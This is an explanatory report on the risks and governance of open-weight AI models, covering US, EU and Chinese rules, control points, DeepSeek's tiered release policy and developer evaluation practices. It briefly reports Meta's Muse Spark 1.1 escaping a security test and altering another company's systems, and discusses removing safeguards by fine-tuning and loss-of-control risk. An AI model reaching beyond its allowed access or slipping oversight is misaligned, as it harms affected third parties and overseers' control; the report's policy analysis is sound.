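Sharing a base model changes the worst case more than the average. Suppose ten products each have a 5% chance of a serious flaw. The expected number of flawed products is 0.5, whether or not they share a base. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten products have one is about one in ten trillion. If the flaw comes only from a shared base and every product inherits it, that chance is 5%. Products built on the same closed model carry the same risk, but the model's provider can correct all of them at once.

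Most of this evidence comes from experiments, since tracing one fault through real products would require knowing which model each product contains. The July break-in could have provided a real-world test, but Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with its public models or datasets. If they had altered a widely used model or dataset unnoticed, every new download would have included the change, though older copies would have been unaffected.

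### What nobody is in a position to count

No one keeps a central record of how people use open models. A hosting company sees only its own customers, a charity sees only the websites its analysts can reach, and a security agency learns only of the incidents that victims discover and report. The IWF expects that many more models have been adapted to make abuse images than it can find, because offenders also keep them offline or exchange them over encrypted networks.

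Under-reporting affects trends as well as totals. If *g* is the true growth in a harm and *d* the growth in the share of cases that observers find, then

observed growth = (1 + *g*) × (1 + *d*) − 1.

A 40% rise in recorded images could mean 40% more images with no change in detection, or equally 20% more images with about 17% better detection, since 1.2 × 1.17 ≈ 1.4. If offenders move to encrypted networks, the recorded number can fall while the harm grows. Figures from one organisation using one method over several years are therefore more useful than a larger total combined from several sources.

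Even a complete count of cases would not show what would have happened without a release. Researchers can't observe a 2026 in which Stability AI had kept Stable Diffusion private or Z.ai had not published GLM-5.2. They might approximate it by comparing two kinds of attack before and after a release, one that the new model makes much easier and one that it barely affects. If monthly cases of the first kind rose from 100 to 150 and those of the second from 100 to 130, the release would be a plausible cause of 20 additional cases a month.

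That estimate assumes the two kinds of attack would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Developers publish new open models every few weeks, and closed models of similar ability usually come out some months earlier, so it would be hard to find a period in which only one thing changed. Incident reports would be more useful if they recorded which model the attacker used, how the investigators knew, and whether they had tried and failed to find out. At present, a report that names no model may mean that the investigators did not look, that they looked and could not tell, or that the attacker did not use AI.

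## Laws and government policy on open weights

Governments have had to make rules for open weights without reliable data on the harm or good that releases do. In 2024 the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy, concluded that there was not enough evidence on marginal risks and benefits to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. Open models have become far more capable since then, but the United States, the European Union and China still have no general ban on publishing weights. The US government leaves the decision to developers and puts legal pressure on chips and hosted services. The EU imposes duties that are heaviest for models trained with the most compute. China encourages open release but is building a licensing system that could later restrict it.

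### United States

NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence about open models, compare it with thresholds of concern, and act if a model crosses one. The thresholds matter most because without them officials can keep collecting evidence and never have to decide whether to act. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are the kind of evidence NTIA wanted. They measure how capable the models are and how far they trail closed ones, but don't include a score at which the government would step in.

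Early attempts at binding rules did not cover open weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of the most heavily trained models. The controls excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. President Trump also rescinded the Biden administration's order on safety standards and reporting by advanced AI developers (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

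The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open release but left the choice to each developer. It did so partly for foreign policy reasons, since American technology is more likely to become the standard if companies and universities abroad build on American models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that Washington sees advanced open-weight models as geostrategically valuable, and they criticize governments for leaving the risks largely unaddressed.

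The government has since shown that it can act much faster against a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide. The department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the reversal showed the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

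A similar letter to the developer of an open model could have stopped its next release, but the copies already downloaded would have kept working. US export rules also generally do not cover published software.

Later that summer the administration started a voluntary safety review for highly capable models. Few details are public, but MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. MacCarthy calls the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to take part may face export controls.

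MacCarthy's main objection is that publishing a model's weights does not make it safer. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a vendor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If reviewing version 1.1 was worthwhile, it makes little sense to skip reviewing version 1.2 just because its weights would be public.

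Defenders of the exclusion argue that a review would be pointless because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that safeguards on closed models can also fail, through fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is weak because a closed provider can monitor its customers and close their accounts, while TamperBench found that every open model it tested could be made harmful. A better reply is that reviewers could test a version with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The result would then depend on the model's capabilities, which matter more when nobody can recall the release.

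### The dispute over Chinese models

In the summer of 2026, some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described sanctions as "on the table", according to an essay in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication. In response, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also opposed export controls, arguing that they fail to achieve their aims and have serious unintended consequences. It favoured relying on the firms that provide access to models instead.

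By mid-October, the US government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response: bans on government purchases, support for American competitors, and technical defences against distillation. For example, Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history in ways that helped them extract the model's reasoning.

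On 19 November, a Commerce Department rule on access to advanced chips took effect. Data centres outside China had been renting such chips to Chinese companies, which could then train models on hardware they were not allowed to buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips that a data centre will use to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing a loophole that he said China had used for years.

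The rule makes future Chinese models more expensive to train but doesn't affect existing ones. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the government's chip controls and American companies' measures against distillation. A developer with few chips has to divide them between training its next model and serving its customers. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve the model. Losing access to rented chips could therefore slow Chinese developers down but, perversely, give them another reason to release the models they do train.

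On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. It found that American businesses already use them widely, that much of this use is hard to track, and that no American open model competes at the same price and performance. None of the five headings for its recommendations proposes a general ban; they include "Build the American Alternative" and "Know What Is Running".

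The committee chairmen compare the models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 congressional warning because it was affordable and worked. Removing it took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The comparison is fair about how dependence grows, since price and performance drive adoption in both cases. It is less convincing about the difficulty of switching, because a company can replace a model without replacing physical equipment, although it would have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests. A downloaded model also needs no connection to its maker, whereas network equipment usually needs updates and support. The more relevant worry is that a hidden flaw could survive in derived models. The committee warns in its report that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave, which is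 a reason to develop better tests and record which model each product contains.

### European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed of these laws. It applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video.

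The EU AI Act reduces the duties for models released under a free and open-source licence. The developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence has to let people use, change and share the model. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires very large companies to seek separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences have done. "Open-weight" and "open-source" are therefore different categories in EU law, and some open-weight developers do not qualify for the reduced duties.

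| Duty | Closed model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
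| Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The reasoning behind the exemption is that publishing a model already provides much of the transparency the paperwork is meant to ensure. The duties concerning training data and copyright remain because weights don't reveal what data the model was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold on other grounds. Transparency about a model does not replace testing it for dangerous capabilities. The Act's preamble supports early contact with developers who plan an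 open release because compliance measures may be harder to carry out afterwards.

A compute threshold is easy to apply, but it may miss the open models that matter most. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b each took only about half the threshold amount of compute to train. An open model that matches last year's closed models with less compute can make their capabilities available to many more people without triggering the presumption. The Commission would then have to designate the model individually, which requires evidence about that model.

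Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Özcan and colleagues cite a report that Mistral, a French developer of open models, had committed to it. They note that the Code recognises how hard it is to monitor an open model after release, so it encourages developers to concentrate instead on building in safeguards before release, documenting the model clearly, and telling later users about the risks.

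### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider under the Act and take on the duties in the table. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for the modification at a third of the compute used to train the original model. A hypothetical example shows how far below that threshold most companies are.

Suppose a Danish insurer downloads an open model with 30 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the original training took

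6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

so the model is general-purpose but below the systemic-risk threshold. A third of this is 9 × 10²³. The insurer fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of its own letters and policies, which takes

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

That is 1/50,000 of the limit, so the insurer does not become a provider of the general-purpose model. If it did become one, its duties, such as documenting training data, would apply only to its modification.

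Many open-weight developers do not publish how much compute they used. In those cases, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one with systemic risk. The insurer would still be far below both limits.

Its other duties depend on what it does with the model. If it puts the model into a chatbot, it must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. If it builds a system that sets prices for individual health insurance, it will also have to meet the stricter rules for high-risk systems once those apply, even though the original model has an open licence. A bank that used the same weights to summarise meetings would have far fewer duties.

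In one case, a company can take on a model provider's duties without retraining the model. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, the guidelines treat whoever builds the model into a product for the European market as its provider.

The compute test keeps ordinary businesses out of a regime meant for large developers, but compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. O'Brien and colleagues' longest retraining run used about 0.06% as many tokens as the main stage of pretraining. The EU's limit of one third is about 600 times higher, so someone who fine-tunes away a model's refusals and publishes the result will almost never become its provider under this test. Lowering the limit would catch more of these people, but also the insurer and thousands of others who make harmless changes. A test based on what changed, such as a large drop in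 refusals, would match the danger better, but it would require many small companies to run safety tests that they don't currently run.

Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to restrict or recall a model. A recall stops the official distribution of an open model, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The Act also doesn't cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and people who use a model to commit fraud are unlikely to keep documentation for the regulator.

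### China

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and sharing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's next point was about risk and the need to "ensure security and controllability". Some observers nonetheless took his call for openness as an unqualified endorsement of open weights. China's 2023 rules on generative AI similarly require equal emphasis on development and security. Those rules apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the dangers of advanced models.

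Webster infers that the Chinese government did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because it has the power to stop its companies from publishing weights. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and possibly cloud customers, and they undercut expensive American services. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online in China, and few private citizens have the hardware to run the largest models. Webster finds a cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible trigger.

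Officials began to act on such concerns on 16 October, when two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. In a published interview, China's commerce ministry said that exports of technology for automatically generating and mutating malicious code, for example, would be prohibited, while exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would need a licence. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the leading general models as another target of the proposal. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

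The ministry's answers show that the treatment of a restricted model depends on how it leaves the country:

| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a hosted interface, website or app | Outside the controls |
| As a small version running on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| By open-source release | Automatic licence |
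| By installing it locally for a foreign customer | Ordinary control as a technology export |
| Already public before the rules | Outside the controls |

China's draft takes almost the opposite approach to the one the US government took in June. The Commerce Department treated access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export, while published weights generally fall outside US controls. The draft covers the transfer of the technology itself but not hosted access. This is probably because American officials wanted to keep foreigners from using a capability, while Chinese officials want to keep track of technology leaving the country.

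An automatic licence is a mild requirement, and the ministry expects to grant one almost as soon as a company applies. But it would establish that open release is a kind of export that needs permission, which the government could later make harder to get. Catherine Thorbecke likewise argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing has made clear it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so.

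The draft also does not say whether a general-purpose model that can generate malicious code counts as technology for doing so. Epoch AI, for example, used GLM-5.3, a general-purpose open model, to build working attacks on Firefox. If such a model counts, its export would be prohibited, and an automatic licence would not change that. If it does not, the prohibition may apply only to specialised tools that a capable general model can replace. To decide, regulators would need tests and a threshold, as NTIA's proposal would have required in the United States.

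Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Until the revised list takes effect, companies must register certain transfers of the listed technologies, and each company judges for itself whether a transfer is covered. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that an account linked to state television told AI companies they could continue business as usual.

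### Where control is still possible

Khawam argues that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, but that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints. A government could intervene at roughly four points: the developer before publication, the sites that distribute weights, the companies that rent out computing power, and the organisations that use the models.

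Only before a model's weights are published can one decision affect every copy. A mistake at this stage also loses the most benefits, since a government that blocks a harmless model deprives everyone who would have used it. In the United States, a licensing rule might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing regime should include free speech protections anyway.

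A government also needs some power over the developer, as China has over Moonshot AI and the United States has over Meta. For foreign developers, MacCarthy suggests making compliance with safety rules a condition of access to the American market. That would matter to a company that sells Americans hosted access to its models, but much less to one that only posts free weights.

Export controls are poorly suited to open release because they depend on knowing the customer. According to a Just Security essay on software export bans, such bans would force developers to check who downloads a model, which would destroy the core of open access. The bans would also do little about misuse inside the exporting country.

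**Distribution sites.** Hugging Face and a few similar sites handle much of the distribution of open-weight models, and a court or regulator could order one to remove a model. MacCarthy expects such orders to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would avoid them. He compares the objection that criminals would get them anyway to the slogan "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns." The comparison has limits because a file is much easier to copy than a gun. Still, a ban can reduce harm by hindering casual users, even if organised groups get round it.

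**Rented computing power.** Cloud companies know their customers and can cut them off. How much this achieves depends on how many people need to rent. Let *h* be the share of harmful use that runs on rented machines, *u* the share of those machines that a government can reach, and *m* the share of cut-off users who move to a host it cannot reach. Then

share of harmful use prevented = *h* × *u* × (1 − *m*).

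Suppose 90% of the harmful use of a very large model runs on rented machines, a government can reach 60% of those machines, and half the users it cuts off find another host. The government then prevents 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27% of the harm. For a model that runs on a laptop, the share on rented machines might be 10%, and the same effort prevents 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show why controls on hosting suit models the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro and do almost nothing about small image models. The controls will also become less effective as small models become more capable.

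The formula assumes that hosts can recognise harmful use, but in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, no hosting company refused or intervened. A duty to monitor would therefore require a way to tell an attacker from a security team. In July, Hugging Face found that closed providers could not do this. MacCarthy acknowledges that American law cannot easily reach foreign hosts, which is a larger gap, and proposes cooperation with China on narrow technical risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

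Governments can regulate the organizations that deploy open-weight models, such as hospitals, banks and government agencies. These organizations are identifiable, already have regulators and face consequences if they break the rules. Rules for deployers work even if the original developer is anonymous or abroad, and they can depend on how a model is used, as the EU's rules for high-risk systems do. Bans on government purchases are another rule of this kind. Such rules can reduce accidents and leaks of sensitive data, but they can't replace other controls because they don't stop people who intend harm.

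The best point of control therefore depends on the harm. If a flaw makes a medical assistant unreliable, regulators can act through the hospitals that use it. If someone uses a very large model for deliberate cyberattacks, governments can exert some control through hosts. For sexual images from a small model already on thousands of home computers, governments have only the slower tools they use against other crimes, such as prosecuting the people who make and share the images. If the harm is severe and the model is small enough to run anywhere, the decision whether to publish it is the only one likely to make much difference.

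### The sovereignty argument

Rules that restrict open release also affect countries that had no part in writing them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed the consequences for national independence in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* in October 2026, while China's draft was out for consultation.

The sovereignty argument for open weights is that few countries can afford to train a leading model. According to an essay in Just Security on American technological power, most governments, universities and start-ups are likely to build on open models, which they can adapt to local languages and laws. A ministry that relies on a closed foreign service depends on both the company and the government that regulates it. When Anthropic switched off two models in June because of an order from Washington, customers in allied countries lost access and had no say in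 the decision. The order would not have affected a ministry running a downloaded model.

The same essay argues that if the United States shut down its own open-weight development, other countries would probably keep using open models, but Chinese ones. The House committee describes Chinese open release as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. Both views treat open weights as a source of influence, so a country that adopts them to gain independence may end up depending on someone else.

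Downloading a model protects users well against a sudden cut-off, because nobody can withdraw the copy, but less well against a halt in new releases. If Beijing stopped granting licences in 2027, a ministry would still have its 2026 model, but it would get no official corrections or successor, while attackers and competitors moved on to better models. According to the Straits Times column, foreign start-ups and research institutions would suffer even more than China's own industry if the supply ended.

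Users of open-weight models depend on hardware too. The US chip rule of November also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because officials feared that the chips would be diverted. Qualifying American-owned customers are exempt. A Brazilian university can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without permission, but its supplier may need a US licence to deliver the machines to run it.

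A country can reduce these dependencies by keeping more than one model in use, so that it would still have a successor if Chinese or American releases stopped. It can also pay for a fully open model of its own, as Switzerland has with Apertus, and keep the people and data needed to train the next version. Such a model will probably be weaker than the best Chinese or American one, which matters less for a tax office answering routine questions than for a cyber defence agency.

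## How developers decide what to release

In the United States, the EU and China, developers still make most decisions about publishing weights. Company policies describe how developers intend to decide, and reviews of their published tests give some idea of what they do in practice.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on large-scale risks. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes the process in detail. It works roughly like this:

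1. DeepSeek tests each model in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model, as 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, explains.
2. In each area, the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.
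3. They assess hosting and open release separately, so approval for one does not carry over to the other. Before an open release, they repeat the tests with the service-side safeguards switched off.
4. They compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones, and assign it a tier in each area.
5. They estimate the remaining risk, recording its severity, likelihood and uncertainty, and how much the release adds both by itself and cumulatively.

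If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not go ahead. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Pass the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with the best open model or above it, but below the closed frontier | Analyse the distance to DeepSeek's red lines, apply safeguards, test without service-side safeguards, consider a staged release, get committee approval |
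| L3 | Level with the closed frontier or above it | As for L2, committee approval and a red-line analysis, which must also document a safety margin |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. The committee has at least seven members, from teams that include management, security, legal and product. It may also invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate a model to be independent of those that manage its release. But some committee members come from the product and operations teams, so commercial considerations can still affect the final decision.

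### A model that leads in one area

DeepSeek assigns tiers by risk area because an overall ranking can hide a dangerous strength. For example, a new model might be mediocre overall but exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The scores below are invented.

| Risk area | New model | Best open model | Best closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 78 | 60 | 75 | L3 |
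| Chemical and biological | 41 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 50 | 58 | 66 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 48 | 62 | L1 |
| Average | 51 | 55 | 68 | – |

DeepSeek's policy bars open release of the model because of its cyber score alone, unless the company documents a safety margin. If the policy used the model's average score instead, the model would be in L1 and DeepSeek could publish it after the usual assessment. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that the company evaluates hosting and open release separately, so it could still host the model if filters and monitoring reduced the cyber risk enough.

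DeepSeek could also try to remove the hacking ability and test the model again. Removing it might be difficult, because Proud and Fram often damaged Bash ability when they tried to remove Perl ability.

### Where the policy leaves room

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out two gaps. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it does not commit to publishing the full margin analysis for its most capable models.

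The policy has no fixed rule about how much to allow for later improvements, so two experts could reach different conclusions and both say they had followed it. Suppose the red line for cyberattacks corresponds to a score of 90 and the model scored 78. One expert considers the 12-point margin ample. Another expects fine-tuning to add 8 points and better software tools to add 6, which would bring the score to 92, over the line.

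Developers have good reasons to leave some room for judgement, because benchmarks go out of date and the same score can mean a different level of risk once defenders have improved their systems. But the more a decision depends on judgement, the more outsiders need to see the reasoning. DeepSeek promises a model card that gives its reasons for the release and summarises the test results, including any from outside evaluators, but readers may not be able to check the size of the safety margin. Publishing the whole analysis could help attackers by revealing which dangerous skills are nearly within reach, so it might be better to give it to an outside assessor.

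The test without service-side safeguards better reflects what people can do with a downloaded copy. But it leaves the model's built-in refusals in place, so it is a weaker test than OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

The lowest tier, L1, compares models' capabilities, but the harm a model does also depends on how many people can run it. A new model that is slightly worse at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro but fits on a laptop would be in L1 for cyberattacks, even though it could give many more people nearly the same ability, with no host to monitor them.

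A model's tier also depends on what competitors have released. If a competitor publishes a model that scores 80 on cyberattacks, the model in the example drops from L3 to L1 even though it hasn't changed. Like the post-AI baseline, this lets small increases in risk add up. DeepSeek does record cumulative risk, and its red lines don't have to move when competitors release models. But the red-line analysis is required only for L2 and L3, so a careless release by another company can exempt DeepSeek's next model from it.

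For now, the strictest rules may seldom apply. Concordia AI found that the August version of V4 Pro was below the best open models in every area it tested, so it would probably have been in L1 throughout. The policy will be tested harder when DeepSeek has a model that leads in one of the four areas.

### What developers publish about their tests

In May 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review of how developers evaluate open-weight models. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing evaluation practices were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches for open models and use four criteria, PE1 to PE4, to review 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria,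 and most met none.

That result is consistent with Casper and colleagues' finding that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models contain no tests of tampering. The two reviews are not entirely independent, because Stephen Casper worked on both. Some developers may also test more than they publish. But an unpublished test is of little use to a hospital choosing a model, which has no way of knowing whether the test was run.

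A count of families also gives a small research model the same weight as one with millions of downloads. The count is good evidence that thorough published evaluation is rare, but it does not show how much of the total risk comes from untested models.

Tse and colleagues explain that to evaluate an open model properly, the developer has to consider a range of possible later versions instead of one finished system. Auditors need full access to the weights and internal states, and should test the model after fine-tuning, pruning, merging and other changes. Tse and colleagues regard testing for dangerous capabilities after hostile fine-tuning as necessary before open release.

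Even a thorough test covers a limited set of versions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a model which passes can have descendants that would fail, and that nothing ensures anyone evaluates those descendants before people use them. Suppose each of 1,000 derived models independently has a 0.1% chance of becoming seriously dangerous. The chance that at least one does is

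1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The numbers are invented, and real derivatives are not independent because many share the same flaws and training data. But the example illustrates how a developer that tests a few typical derivatives can be right about nearly all derivatives and still underestimate the release's risk.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Developers also disagree about how much evidence a release needs. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made this disagreement public. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and Google were among the signatories of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter against broad restrictions.

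The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose prohibition. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They add that relying on a few closed providers would create single points of failure. The signatories want rigorous testing and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and they ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

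Anthropic did not sign the letter, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls the company the most prominent holdout. In a statement Anthropic published a few days after the letter, chief executive Dario Amodei writes that the company has never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Publishing model weights does not affect this risk. His second worry is about models that are misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that have serious alignment problems. For these risks, he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones, because safeguards are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw a release. He thinks banning American companies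 from using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He instead supports keeping advanced chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

Amodei and the letter's signatories agree on much, including that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. One of their main disagreements is whether wide access favours defenders. The letter gives the example of cybersecurity, where a defender with a good model can find and fix flaws. Amodei points to biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

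Both could be right about their own examples. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in supports the signatories' case, though Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox show how quickly the same kind of model can help an attacker. In biology, getting a vaccine to everyone would be much harder than updating a browser. This difference is a reason to set release conditions separately for each risk area, as DeepSeek does.

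The other main disagreement is about when to act. Protections that wait for demonstrated harm will come too late for the model that caused it, which favours testing before release. But a mandatory test could amount to a ban. If models above some level of capability must have safeguards that survive modification, no current open model is likely to pass. The effect of Amodei's proposal therefore depends on the pass mark, which he does not specify. The signatories do not say what test result would lead them to withhold a model.

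### Meta, OpenAI and Mistral

By signing the letter, all three companies publicly committed to supporting open weights and opposing premature restrictions on them. The letter doesn't oblige any of them to publish a particular model, and it contains no rule for deciding which models to withhold.

Of the three, OpenAI has come closest to applying such a rule in public. It keeps its strongest models closed, and it tested gpt-oss against a stated level of capability before releasing it. Its public position has been less clear. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a position against advocates of open models, but by 27 July OpenAI had signed the letter. These positions are compatible if OpenAI wants close scrutiny of the most capable open models but no broad restrictions on the rest.

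Meta seems to decide model by model whether to release weights. In 2025 it published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, its leading model at the time. It has since kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed but plans to release the weights of version 1.2. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had published no assessment of its Llama 4 models against its own safety framework, and that the framework did not commit it to publishing one.

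Mistral has long been known for releasing open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues found that, as of July 2025, it had published a framework for moderating users' inputs, which is a service-side safeguard, but nothing comparable to other companies' frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities.

This does not show that these companies' models are more dangerous than DeepSeek's. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (November 2025) listed no tamper-resistant safeguards for open releases by Meta, Google or xAI either. Such safeguards have mostly failed in independent tests, so their absence reflects the state of the technology more than any one company's choices.

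### Staged release

A developer can release a model in stages. It might first offer the model through its own interface, then give the weights to vetted testers, and finally publish them. Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3 for 11 days before the planned release of its weights, and Z.AI let security partners test GLM-5.3 first.

Each stage is useful only if its results could stop the next one. Hosting a model produces logs of ordinary use and attempted misuse, but little evidence about what happens after fine-tuning. To get that evidence, the developer has to give testers enough time and access to the weights, or at least extensive access to fine-tuning. UK AISI and CAISI were able to publish a preliminary cyber assessment in eleven days, but had little time to try many kinds of modification.

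If the purpose is to give defenders a head start, the developer also needs to measure how fast they are using it. Suppose early access lets security teams find a set of flaws, and half of the affected systems still unrepaired are fixed every *h* days. After *t* days, the share that remains exposed is

2^(−*t*/*h*).

Exposure falls to 10% after about 100 days if *h* is 30 days, and after about 300 days if *h* is 90 days, as it might be for hospital equipment. A developer that sets a 60-day delay in advance would publish with 25% of the systems still exposed in the first case and 63% in the second. Basing the release date on the repair rate would be better, though waiting achieves less once another company has published an equally capable model.

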